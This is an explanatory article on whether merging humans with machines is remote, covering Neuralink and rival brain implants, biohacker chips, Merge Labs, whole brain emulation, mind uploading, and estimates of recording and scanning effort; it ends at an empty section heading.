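# Why the merging of humans and machines is often dismissed as a remote future

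## What does it mean for humans and machines to merge, and what does "remote" mean?

The merging of humans and machines is the idea that human minds and machines could form a single system. Some people who expect this have in mind devices inside the body, especially in the brain. Others expect people to leave the body and live on as minds running on computers. The idea is about a century old, and companies are now pursuing it. In January 2026 Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, launched Merge Labs with several co-founders. The company aims to combine biological intelligence with AI and started with $252 million, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026).

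Hillary Rosner wrote in Scientific American's *Would You Live Forever (If You Could)?* in 2016 that most scientists thought any such future was "much, much farther away" than its proponents claimed. Some think it will never arrive. Whether they are right depends on which technology they are dismissing and what they mean by "remote", and people on either side tend to be vague about both.

### Implants, emulated brains and conscious programs

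An accident in 2016 left Noland Arbaugh paralyzed below the neck. On 28 January 2024 he became the first person to receive a brain implant from Neuralink, a company that Elon Musk founded. A surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. The implant detects the activity of nearby neurons and sends the signals wirelessly to a computer, so Arbaugh can move a cursor by intending to move it. In *The Merge*, the journalist Ashlee Vance calls him "the closest thing we have to a cyborg".

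Neuralink's implant is a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Vance also writes of AI "fused right into" Arbaugh's brain, which goes well beyond the abilities Vance describes. Arbaugh can browse, text and play chess again, which is a great deal for a man who used to tap a screen with a stick in his mouth. But the implant is a new way for him to operate a computer, and his thinking still happens in his brain.

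Some people put technology into their bodies without a doctor. Biohacking once meant amateur biology, but *In Search of Genetic Agency* records that the word now also covers diets, saunas and supplements. The sense relevant to merging is altering one's own body outside medicine, chiefly by implanting chips, magnets or sensors. *Everyday Cyborgs* gives the example of Neil Harbisson, an artist who sees only shades of grey and has an antenna in his skull that lets him hear colour. Zi Teng Wang, a magician in Missouri, put a radio-readable chip in his hand for his act. Jacobs reported in *Magician's implanted RFID chip is now useless after he forgets the password* that Wang later forgot the password and can no longer reprogram the chip.

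Whether Wang is a cyborg depends on where the line is drawn, and enthusiasts disagree about that. *Pioneering neurohackers* asked 13 people who experiment on themselves with neurotechnology what "cyborg" means. Eight required technology that breaks the skin, and only three would count glasses, wearables or phones. Altman's view of merger is much broader. In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post that shares its title with Vance's profile, he wrote that the merge "has already started", because phones and social media feeds already steer what people do and feel. He thought it could take the form of electrodes in the brain or of everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. By that definition, nobody can call merger remote, and the word is no longer useful. In the stricter sense, merger requires minds and machines to become one system, either through implants or by moving minds onto computers.

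Moving a mind onto a computer would start with copying a brain, and the best example so far is work on the fruit fly. Researchers have made a complete map, called a connectome, of the neurons in the adult fly's brain and the synapses, or junctions, between them. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe whole-brain computer models built on this connectome that have correctly predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond. But no existing model of any animal, including the fly, scores well on every dimension they rate.

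The goal of this work is whole brain emulation, where "emulation" has a more exact meaning than in everyday speech. Zanichelli and colleagues take their definitions from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A model is a *simulation* of a brain if it produces the same outputs given the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever goes on inside it. It is an *emulation* if it produces those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail.

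Their example is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, trained on one person's diary. Such a model could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none. The diary model cannot do this because a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it, and many different brains could have written the same pages. The model is therefore a simulation, and imitating the writer's style better would not make it an emulation.

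Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. Under their definition, a model can qualify as an emulation and still be a poor one. The loosest part of the definition is the phrase "chosen level". Nobody knows whether a model needs only neurons and synapses or must include individual molecules, and much of the disagreement about remoteness stems from this uncertainty.

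Mind uploading is more ambitious than emulation. It means emulating one particular person's brain with the aim that this person continues to exist on the computer.

If a far more capable program of the same kind as the diary model, also built from text, felt something when it wrote about grief, a computer would have experiences without anyone having copied a brain. This would be simulated consciousness, meaning subjective experience in a computer, whether it comes from an emulated brain or another kind of program. Strictly speaking, no human has merged with a machine in this case, but it belongs with the others because uploading also depends on computers being able to have experiences.

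Evidence on that premise is limited. In *Could you move from your biological body to a computer?*, an article for The Conversation, the philosopher Clas Weber (2023) points to today's AI systems, which borrow some of the brain's structural principles and perform tasks that require a lot of thought from humans. Weber counts this as useful but inconclusive support for the view that structure is what makes a mind. It is inconclusive because a system may well perform a task without feeling anything, and his examples show only that AI systems can perform the tasks.

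### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) traces the modern idea to Britain in the 1920s. In 1923, the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane published a bestselling essay on the benefits of controlling human genetics. J. D. Bernal answered in 1929 with *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, which discussed space colonies and bionic implants. Literary Hub's *Early Visions of Transhumanism Were… Wild* recounts Bernal's proposal to replace "the useless parts of the body" with better mechanical ones until little remained but a brain in a vat. Bostrom credits the biologist Julian Huxley with the word "transhumanism", which now names the belief that people should use science and technology to radically enhance human abilities. After the Second World War, the theme appeared mostly in science fiction by authors such as Arthur C. Clarke and Stanislaw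 Lem. Bostrom is not a neutral historian of transhumanism, since he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

The computer scientist Ray Kurzweil did the most to popularize the idea. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he described people's intelligence, personality and skills gradually moving to the non-biological part of their minds. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that hopes to send tiny particles into the brain through the nose and control them from a cap fitted with magnetic coils. "Ultimately we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain," he said at the announcement (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). Subsense has not yet gone beyond experiments on mice, and the cap on display did not work.

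Kurzweil wrote about escaping ageing and death, but for Musk and Altman merging with machines is largely a response to AI, so their interest in it rises and falls with what they expect of AI. According to an essay on transhumanism in The Conversation, Musk wants people to reach "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence" so that machines do not leave them behind. Altman argued in a 2017 post that a merge was probably humanity's best case, because two species that both want to dominate the planet will end up in conflict. His public tone has since softened, and a critic in The Nation (2026) contrasted that post with his recent talk of tools that "augment and elevate people".

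### What mind uploading assumes

Bostrom describes uploading as a procedure in three steps. Someone scans a brain in sufficient detail, reconstructs its network of neurons from the scan and adds computer models of each type of neuron, then runs the whole structure on a powerful computer. Weber asks what would have to be true for this to give anyone a longer life, and he finds three assumptions:

- The technology assumption: people will be able to build all this within the coming decades.
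- The artificial mind assumption: a simulated brain would give rise to a real mind. (Weber writes "simulated" where Zanichelli and colleagues would write "emulated".)
- The survival assumption: the person who wakes up on the computer is really you, and not somebody new who has your memories.

Uploading needs all of these conditions to hold. The other futures need fewer, which is a good reason to judge each one separately. Arbaugh's implant works whether or not a computer could ever be conscious. A laboratory that wants an emulated brain for testing psychiatric drugs needs the technology, but might well prefer that the emulation not be conscious. A conscious program that copies no brain needs computers to be capable of experience, but it doesn't require a brain scan or a person's survival in a new form.

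Weber's technology assumption also contains two claims, that people can build the technology and that they will build it soon. A sceptic can accept the first and reject the second.

Bostrom reports that transhumanists themselves disagree about the other two assumptions, that an upload would be conscious and that the original person would have survived. Much of the dispute about consciousness is between functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts are organised and interact, and biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on properties of living tissue that a computation need not share. The difficult case for survival is a scan that leaves the original person alive, so that two people claim to be the same person. Weber thinks that no experiment short of uploading someone can conclusively settle either assumption. Progress in neuroscience could therefore show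 that the engineers are right about technical feasibility and still leave open whether an upload would be conscious and whether the original person would survive.

### Four claims inside one word

Bangor University's *When will I be able to upload my brain to a computer?*, written by a scientist for the public, concludes that uploading is probably "not going to be possible for a good while, if ever". "A good while" and "if ever" are different claims, and people often make two others alongside them. Someone who calls uploading remote may mean that it will come late, that it will probably never come, that it cannot come because the idea is confused, or that it has no bearing on anything people have to decide now.

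In Georgia Tech's *Can You Upload a Human Mind Into a Computer?* (2025), neuroscientist Dobromir Rahnev argues that mind uploading is a long way off. He fully expects it to become a reality one day, but says "we're nowhere close" and would be shocked to see it within a century. He points out that scientists have mapped the whole brain of a fly but only tiny portions of a mouse's, and that they cannot yet replace a single living neuron with an artificial one. Checking his claim requires a record of how fast scanning, recording and computing have improved and an estimate of how far they still have to go. Because the claim is about speed, a sudden fall in the cost of mapping brains would count against it, but an argument about personal identity would not.

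Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist at Princeton, raises a different worry in his 2012 book *Connectome*, as Rosner reports. Neurons also affect one another outside their synapses. If those interactions turn out to be essential, an upload might have to include every atom of the brain, and the computing power for that is "completely out of the question unless your remote descendants survive for galactic timescales". Cheaper scanners would not resolve this, but biological experiments could show how much detail a model can drop and still behave like the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues regard the question as open and want to settle it first in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure far more of the nervous system. Seung's conclusion is conditional, so it gives a reason to doubt uploading but does not prove that it will never happen.

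The physicist Richard Jones goes further in The Conversation's *Could we upload a brain to a computer*, calling uploading "an impossible dream". He argues that an engineer can ignore the voltages in a computer chip because its designers made sure that every state of the circuit corresponds to ones and zeros. Nobody designed the brain, so he sees no reason to expect its activity to translate neatly into digital logic. Without such a translation, an emulation would have to simulate the brain down to its molecules, which no conceivable computer could do.

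If this is right, the speed of progress is irrelevant. But the argument doesn't show that uploading is impossible, because a neat translation could exist even if we have no reason to expect one. Modellers also don't need neurons to behave like logic gates. They write equations for how a neuron's electrical state changes, and the computer solves them. Jones could reply that the equations leave out molecules that matter. He may be right, but this is Seung's objection again, and laboratory work can test it. To show that uploading is impossible whatever biologists find, a critic would have to attack the artificial mind assumption or the survival assumption. Jones also writes that uploading could not happen in the foreseeable future and that talk of it "distorts our scientific priorities". He therefore makes claims about timing, possibility and importance in one short article, and a reader persuaded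 of one may come away believing all three.

The claim about importance does not depend on whether the technology would work. The essayist on transhumanism in The Conversation argues that billionaires offer "a grandiose narrative of a resplendent future to distract from the current moment", while AI systems already do social and environmental harm and companies gain when governments worry about the long term instead. Testing this claim requires evidence on whether concern for distant futures draws attention and money away from present harms, and whether anything done now would make a difference later. The essayist argues mainly from who benefits, which is a reason for suspicion but does not measure whether attention or money has been diverted.

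A merger can also be important even if it is far off. Merge Labs says that it is thinking "in decades rather than years", and investors funded it anyway. Bostrom argues that even a small chance of such technologies arriving soon would deserve serious attention, because the effects would be so extreme. That argument is incomplete unless attention now can achieve something. The ethicist Ronald Sandler, whom Rosner interviewed, suggests one benefit, even if no upload ever runs: "Thinking about the limit case can teach you about the near-term case."

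## How close have implants and biohacking come to joining brains with machines?

Implants are the only route to merger that people already live with. More than 30 people have received a Neuralink device, and a man with paralysis has kept a full-time job with the help of electrodes that turn his attempts to speak into text. As used today, both devices only read from the brain, and what they read is narrower than talk of merging suggests.

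### From spikes to a cursor or a voice

A neuron signals by firing a spike, a jump in voltage that reverses within a few thousandths of a second. An electrode can pick up a single neuron's spikes only if its tip is very close to the cell, so surgeons have to put electrodes into the brain tissue to record them. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. Many academic groups use the Utah array, a small rigid plate with electrodes sticking out like the bristles of a brush.

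Most of these electrodes go into the motor cortex, which often keeps working after paralysis. When someone with a broken neck tries to move a hand, neurons there still fire, but the signal doesn't get past the injury. Different attempted movements produce different patterns of firing, and a program called a decoder converts these patterns into commands. Researchers have to train the decoder for each user by recording the firing while the person attempts known movements, such as trying to follow a dot across a screen with a paralysed hand. With enough of these examples, the decoder can estimate the intended movement from new firing alone.

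*High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* describes an older trial that used two decoding algorithms together. A Kalman filter combined its last estimate of the cursor's motion with the newest neural firing to smooth out noise, and a second algorithm detected when the person was trying to click.

Some newer systems don't use a cursor. Smithsonian Magazine describes a study in which two people attempted 30 different finger motions, moving each finger up, down or into a curl, and a computer matched each motion to a key on a virtual keyboard. A language model then corrected the text. One participant reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. The other, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, typed more slowly. Mass General Brigham reports that the two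 needed as few as 30 sentences to calibrate their devices.

Speech decoders apply the same method to the muscles of the mouth and throat. The Russian news report *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026) describes how Kenneth Schock, who has ALS, imagined speaking a sentence. The system picked up signals meant for his tongue and larynx, converted them into phonemes (the sounds that make up words) and assembled these into words. It then said "I love you" in a synthetic voice modelled on his own before the illness.

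The same report stresses that the implant doesn't read thoughts. The user has to make a deliberate mental effort, and stray thoughts and memories stay private. That describes the device fairly, but the boundary between deliberate and private thought is less firm than it sounds. In 2025, other researchers decoded inner speech in real time, though with unstable accuracy. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) notes that a speech decoder has to separate what a user is preparing to say from words the user is silently reading, imagining or holding back.

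The signals also drift. Electrodes shift slightly and the state of the body changes, so a decoder that worked well one week can work poorly the next. Neuralink's participants spent about 55 minutes a week recalibrating, mostly in daily sessions of 10 minutes, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). In October 2026 the company reported a partial remedy. It trained software on more than 50,000 hours of participants' brain recordings, largely without labels saying what the person was trying to do, so that the software could pick out recurring patterns from the noise. Some participants then needed only 10 minutes of calibration a week. In one experiment, a decoder calibrated about 20 months earlier was still usable. These are the company's own results, but they address a problem that would make any implant tiresome to live with.

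### Why writing into the brain is harder

A decoder can misread many neurons and still be useful, because neighbouring cells carry overlapping information and a user who sees the cursor veer off will correct it. Errors matter more when writing signals into the brain. The brain's own signals depend on particular cells firing at particular moments, but current from an electrode excites whatever cells and fibres are nearby, including ones with unrelated functions.

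Engineers would also need to know which pattern of stimulation to write. When they train a device to read brain activity, they can tell the user what to attempt, so they already have the labels. To learn what a pattern of stimulation means, they have to apply it and ask the person what they perceived, repeatedly. Kovalev, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Autoencoders Learn Perception-Relevant Representations from Resting State Neural Data*, worked with a blind volunteer who had an electrode array in the visual cortex. They had 14.6 hours of spontaneous activity to train on, but they say that labelled trials of perception are scarce and that this is a bottleneck for such devices generally.

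Implants can write information into the nervous system where the body provides a simple code. The inner ear is arranged by pitch, from high at one end to low at the other, so the designers of cochlear implants know roughly what a pulse at each position will sound like. Nobody has found a similar layout for memories or beliefs. Vision lies in between, because the visual cortex contains a rough map of what the eyes see. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists its vision implant as an "upcoming" trial, and the milestone it reports so far is an implant in a blind cat. The company's two active trials, for controlling devices and for speech, both read signals from the brain.

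Jiang doubts that electrodes, however good, could write a skill into someone's brain. Suppose someone recorded a concert pianist's brain activity and reproduced it in a beginner. The pattern fits the reach and strength of the pianist's hands, and it depends on years of hearing and correcting mistakes. To work in the beginner, it would have to match the beginner's muscles and senses. Stimulation might still speed up practice. Jiang deliberately leaves open whether purely factual knowledge, such as French vocabulary, could be written in this way.

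### The trials in late 2026

The best-documented result comes from an academic group. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark, Peracha and colleagues, 2026) followed one man with ALS for nearly two years. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present. He communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, and he also used the implant to move a cursor. In formal tests, he tried to say words shown on a screen, and the decoder correctly identified more than 99% of them from a vocabulary of 125,000. The study's published *Peer Review File* describes four arrays with 64 channels each, a quarter of the electrodes in a Neuralink implant.

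He rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct, a looser standard than the one used in the tests. According to Nature Asia (2026), accuracy in natural conversation still needs work, carers need some training and the study had only one participant. Studies this small are typical of the field. A 2025 review, *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, found 15 studies of electrodes implanted in brain tissue for communication, covering a total of 29 cases.

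Electrodes that rest on the brain's surface pick up a blurrier signal, but it seems to drift less. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*, a review of rehabilitation research, describes a person with ALS who controlled computer applications with six spoken commands for three months without recalibrating. Another person used an implant at home for around seven years without major technical failures. Six commands are far fewer than a vocabulary of 125,000 words, but reliability may matter more to someone who cannot move or speak.

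Of the companies discussed here, Neuralink has the most recipients. It announced 21 participants in January 2026 and counted more than 30 by late November. Seven of them are in Britain, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*.

Within weeks of Neuralink's first human implant surgery, some of the threads pulled back from Noland Arbaugh's brain. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* gives a malfunction rate of 80–85%, which would leave roughly 150 to 200 of the 1,024 electrodes working. Neuralink changed how it processed the remaining signals, and Arbaugh's control improved. In the second recipient, Musk estimated that about 400 electrodes were giving signals. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's own publications, later changes improved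 the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants, and Neuralink reports no serious adverse events related to the device. Outside researchers would need data on individual patients to check either claim.

In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to begin a "pivotal" trial of its brain implant in people with ALS. A pivotal trial is designed to produce the evidence for a marketing application. Neuralink described this one as the first for an implantable brain-computer interface (BCI) in the United States. It will test whether people can control digital devices well enough to gain independence in daily life, and whether the implant stays safe and reliable, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). Neuralink didn't say how many people it will enrol.

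Neuralink's permission to run a trial does not allow it to sell the implant. unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026) reports that participants should expect to commit about 24 months, and that FDA review of a new kind of brain implant may take another 12 to 18 months after the company applies. If the first participants start in early 2027 and Neuralink waits for their full two years, approval for people with severe paralysis would come in about 2030 at the earliest. Slow recruitment would delay it, and a shorter follow-up period could bring it forward. Regulators would have to weigh the risks and benefits separately for healthy people who want to merge with a computer, because they would undergo brain surgery for a much smaller benefit.

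Musk's own timetable has been faster. On 31 December 2025 he wrote that Neuralink would start "high-volume production" and move to almost entirely automated surgery in 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. In June the company announced that, for the first time in its trials, it had inserted threads through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, without cutting it open. But the number of participants rose only from 21 in January to a little over 30 in November, or one or two new recipients a month.

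Three of Neuralink's rivals have taken different approaches. Synchron threads a mesh tube with 16 electrodes through a blood vessel to a position beside the motor cortex. This avoids open brain surgery but yields a coarser signal, suited to simple selections on a screen. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film with 1,024 electrodes on the surface of the brain. In 2025 the FDA cleared it for up to 30 days, which is enough for surgical mapping but not for long-term use. Paradromics puts electrodes into the tissue, as Neuralink does, but started with speech. Its chief executive, Matt Angle, argues in techyes' *Neuralink bcis bet* that Neuralink was wrong to start with movement, because being able to talk to loved ones again does more for a patient's life. If Neuralink is right that its pivotal trial is the first in the United States, none of the three has begun one there.

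### What biohackers put under their skin

Biohackers use much simpler devices. A common choice is a near-field communication (NFC) chip, like those in contactless bank cards, sealed in a capsule about the size of a grain of rice and injected into the hand. The chip has no battery, so when the wearer holds it against a phone or a door lock, that device powers it by radio, and the chip sends back a number or a web link. Zi Teng Wang's chip, the one whose password he forgot, works in much the same way. It has no connection to his brain and would work just as well on a key ring.

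A magnet implanted in the fingertip comes closer to the nervous system. The changing magnetic field near a running motor or transformer makes the magnet vibrate, which stimulates the touch receptors around it and lets the wearer feel the field. Neil Harbisson's antenna similarly converts colour into sound, which he hears through the bone of his skull. Both devices deliver new information through senses the person already had, as a hearing aid or a vibrating phone does.

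The chips and magnets that biohackers implant don't record from neurons, so none of the wearer's thinking can pass to a machine or take place in one. A bigger chip would have the same limitation. Going from biohacking to a brain-computer interface requires either a neurosurgeon or a way to reach neurons without one.

### Merge Labs and the search for a gentler interface

Merge Labs hopes to find that other way. Press accounts disagree about who founded it. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) names six co-founders: the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, and the entrepreneurs Alex Blania, Sandro Herbig and Sam Altman, with Altman taking part "in a personal capacity". OpenAI invested in the first funding round but did not say how much. Hypebeast's *OpenAI Leads $252 Million USD Bet on Sam Atlamn's Merge Labs* cites a Bloomberg report that the company will begin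 with medical uses and later move on to consumers.

NR Times' *OpenAI invests in Sam Altman’s brain-computer interface startup* quotes the startup's launch statement, which says that BCIs need "several orders of magnitude" more bandwidth and brain coverage and must become much less invasive. The company proposes to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes", to send and receive information by methods such as ultrasound, and to avoid implants in brain tissue. That wording would still allow a device under the skull but outside the brain.

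Ultrasound is attractive because it reaches deep into the brain. SiliconANGLE (2026) traces the company to a project at Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit research group that built an ultrasound device for imaging the brain, and reports that the device has a longer range than electrodes. But this kind of imaging is slow because it usually tracks blood flow. Active neurons draw in more blood, but the change takes a second or more, while a spike lasts a few thousandths of a second. The skull also weakens and distorts the sound.

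The molecules are presumably meant to close this gap. Shapiro's academic laboratory has engineered cells to make tiny gas-filled protein shells that reflect ultrasound. If a molecule changed how it reflected sound whenever a neuron fired, ultrasound could detect the firing more directly. To use this method in people, though, Merge Labs would probably have to get new genes into a great many neurons, safely and for years, and then pick out the neurons' signals through the skull fast enough to be useful. OpenAI's announcement describes approaches under development and gives no performance figures. Merge Labs has a promising idea, experienced researchers and a lot of money, but it is at an earlier stage than Neuralink, whose device people already use every day.

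### How long until a device could record every neuron?

Suppose that a true merger required a machine to follow every neuron in the brain. Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How Advances in Neural Recording Affect Data Analysis*, looked back over five decades of experiments and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Starting from 1,000, the sum is:

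log₂(86,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 26.4 doublings

26.4 × 7 years ≈ 185 years

The estimated wait changes little with the starting count. Beginning with 200 neurons, closer to what Arbaugh's damaged implant might have recorded, adds only 16 years. Shortening the doubling time has a larger effect, cutting the wait to about 132 years if the count doubles every five years and about 79 if it doubles every three. Light microscopes have already followed around a million neurons at once in mice. Starting from that count would require only about 16 doublings, but the technique relies on genetically altered neurons and a window in the skull.

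Human implants show no sign of beating the historical trend of one doubling every seven years. Neuralink published a chip design for 1,024 electrodes in 2021, and its implant still has 1,024 in 2026. At the historical pace, it would have about 1,700. The comparison is a little unfair, since a company in the middle of clinical trials has good reason not to change its design. But even a thousandfold increase would take ten doublings, or 70 years at that pace, so Merge Labs needs a method that improves faster than the trend.

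The extrapolation could also be too optimistic. Exponential growth in the number of neurons recorded in laboratories can stop when the hardware runs out of room. Each electrode displaces tissue, and its electronics give off heat. If the machine has to send signals back to the brain, it must stimulate neurons as well as record them.

The weakest part of this calculation is probably the assumption that a merger requires connecting to every neuron. The two halves of a human brain seem to produce one mind, yet the main bundle between them has about 200 million fibres, far fewer than the neurons on either side. Reaching that number from 1,000 would take about 18 doublings, or some 123 years. Useful results need even fewer connections. Card and colleagues restored conversation with 256 electrodes, and Neuralink's users got faster while their electrode count stayed the same. So 185 years is a reasonable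 estimate for reaching every neuron, but an engineer building an implant may never need to do that.

### Would more bandwidth join a mind to a machine?

Neuralink's case for going beyond medicine is that people think faster than they can type or speak. It argues that a direct connection would remove this bottleneck and let people keep pace with AI. Jiang calls the underlying assumption, that meaningful communication will grow in step with the interface's capacity, the "BCI I/O myth".

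One measurement poses a problem for the argument. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, surveys human activities including typing, movement, perception and memory. Jiang reports that information in each tends to flow at about 10 bits per second. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and ten bits settle a choice among about 1,000. The measure counts only what changes the outcome of the task. In typing, for example, it counts which key someone hits but not how hard they hit it.

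Results from implants can be put on roughly the same scale, in bits per second. English text carries about one bit per character, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before. At five characters to a word, 56 words a minute is a little under 5 bits per second. Cursor tests are scored differently, by how quickly and accurately the user picks targets, so text and cursor results are only loosely comparable.

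| Activity | Reported rate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing by attempted finger movements (Mass General Brigham) | 22 words a minute | about 2 |
| Typing by imagined finger movements, Neuralink's best (Tesla Mag) | 40 words a minute | about 3 |
| Attempted speech (Card and colleagues) | 56 words a minute | about 5 |
| Ordinary conversation | about 150 words a minute | about 13 |
| Computer mouse, able-bodied users (Tesla Mag) | – | 8–10 |
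| Cursor by implant, Neuralink's record (Chip.pl) | – | 11.32 |

People who can't speak still have a lot to gain from better implants, because the best speech implant would have to be nearly three times as fast to match normal conversation. For everyone else, the table is discouraging. Neuralink's record holder, who didn't use their hands, did only slightly better than a person with a mouse. Zheng and Meister joke that a future Neuralink with a huge number of channels might let people communicate about as fast as they can by phone.

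One objection to the existing measurements is that they capture the speed of the body. If fingers and mouths are the bottleneck, every behaviour will look slow even if thought is faster. Jiang accepts that the measurements don't rule this out. The cursor record is some evidence against it, since bypassing the hand did not reveal thought running at 100 bits per second. But the evidence isn't strong, because the user still had to find each target by eye and the decoder worked from about a thousand electrodes at most.

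Another objection is that the figure of 10 bits per second leaves out most of what a brain does. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions each second, but each turn requires precise adjustments of grip, force and timing. An implant that controlled a robotic hand this precisely would have to carry far more than 10 bits per second. Jiang answers that these adjustments help carry out a decision and are not extra decisions. An interface that took over more of them could help the user move more skilfully, but not necessarily choose or think any faster.

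A low rate is also less of a handicap than it sounds, because people can convey a lot in a few words when they share a language and a situation with the listener. Similarly, one short instruction to a capable computer program can start hours of work. Neuralink is already testing something like this. Business Today reports that users can think "Hey Neuralink" to call up an AI agent based on Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, and have it carry out a task. This could help someone who can't move, but a person who can speak can do the same thing by talking to a phone.

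Software could raise the rate further by guessing what the user wants. OpenAI expects future interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent" from "limited and noisy signals", and predictive decoders can already spare users some selections. But as Jiang points out, a word may be active in the brain's language system when it is only one of several candidates, and people prepare actions that they then cancel. If the user has to confirm each guess, the user's own pace limits the exchange again, but without confirmation the software will output some things the user never decided to say. Removing that step would bring user and machine closer to a single system than anything in trials today, though it's hard to see why a user would want it.

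## What would have to be measured and computed to emulate a human brain?

To count as whole, an emulation of a human brain would have to include more than 77 billion neurons, whereas an implant can be useful when it records from a few hundred. Researchers would need to record living neurons to find out how they respond to their inputs, and map a dead brain to find out which neurons connect to which. Then they would have to combine both sets of data in a computer model and run it.

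### Recording a living brain

A wiring map can show that one neuron connects to another, but not how many incoming spikes the second neuron needs before it fires or how quickly it recovers afterwards. Modellers set values like these by comparing the model with recordings from living tissue. They hold back some recordings to test whether the model predicts activity they didn't use to build it.

The million-neuron recordings in mice use calcium imaging. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons make a protein that glows when the cell is active, then film the brain through a microscope. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, these recordings read each neuron only twice a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), assumes 200 readings a second from each of 86 billion neurons, or 17.2 trillion readings a second in all.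 That is more than eight million times the total rate of the mouse recordings. Schons led the project behind the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, so the two sources are not independent.

Faster cameras wouldn't make it possible to image every neuron in a human brain, because brain tissue scatters light. A microscope can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres, and a human brain measures about 93 millimetres from top to bottom. The method also requires genetic engineering, which rules it out in people for now. Neurosurgeons have instead made recordings during operations with Neuropixels probes, which are thin silicon needles with hundreds of recording sites. In one study of eight patients, a single probe picked up about 100 neurons at once, for 10 to 20 minutes. Functional MRI covers the whole brain, but even a fine-grained scan averages the activity of tens of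 thousands of neurons in each cubic millimetre and blurs it over several seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a complete recording of a human brain, neuron by neuron, is "permanently out of reach".

Even a complete recording of a brain's activity might not be enough to emulate it. Two neurons that always fire together may be influencing each other, or a third neuron may be driving both. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to make one neuron fire and see what the other does. In animals, researchers can do this with optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically altered neurons on or off. In people, the closest equivalent is to inject current into single cells in slices of brain that surgeons have removed for medical reasons.

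### Scanning a dead brain

Dead tissue doesn't move, so a laboratory can spend years imaging it. The standard tool is the electron microscope, because an ordinary light microscope can't separate objects less than about 250 nanometres apart. The gap between two neurons at a synapse is only 20 to 30 nanometres wide, and the finest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres across. Technicians preserve the brain with chemicals and stain it with heavy metals such as osmium, which make the cell membranes stand out. They then cut the tissue into slices about 30 to 100 nanometres thick and image each slice with a beam of electrons.

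To follow structures this small, researchers want three-dimensional pixels, or voxels, about 10 nanometres on each side. A cubic centimetre contains 10¹⁸ such voxels, so a human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 × 10²¹.

Nobody has scanned even a whole mouse brain at this resolution. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds research, estimated that it would take 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years, as Schons reports. The estimate scales up to a human brain as follows:

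20 microscopes × 5 years = 100 microscope-years for a mouse

1,200 cm³ ÷ 0.5 cm³ = 2,400 mouse brains to a human brain

100 × 2,400 = 240,000 microscope-years for a human

Microscope speed leads to a similar estimate. The best machines split the electron beam into 91 smaller beams that scan side by side, and they image up to 200 million voxels a second, averaged over time that includes maintenance and sample changes. At that speed, one machine would need about 190,000 years to image 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels.

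On Wellcome's figures, finishing in ten years would therefore take about 24,000 microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a published estimate of about 30,000 and put the price of an advanced instrument at $0.5 million to $10 million. At those prices, 24,000 microscopes would cost $12 billion to $240 billion, excluding maintenance. This would be an industrial project on the scale of several chip factories, but it requires no new physics.

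The images would fill 1 to 1.4 zettabytes at one byte per voxel, and twice that at two bytes. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), puts humanity's digital storage at tens to hundreds of zettabytes, so one brain's uncompressed images would take up a noticeable share of it. One method compresses electron microscope images up to 128-fold without impairing the later tracing of neurons, which would reduce the total to about 10 exabytes, or a hundredth of a zettabyte. Storage would still be expensive, but it is one of the more manageable requirements.

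### Following 86 billion neurons through the images

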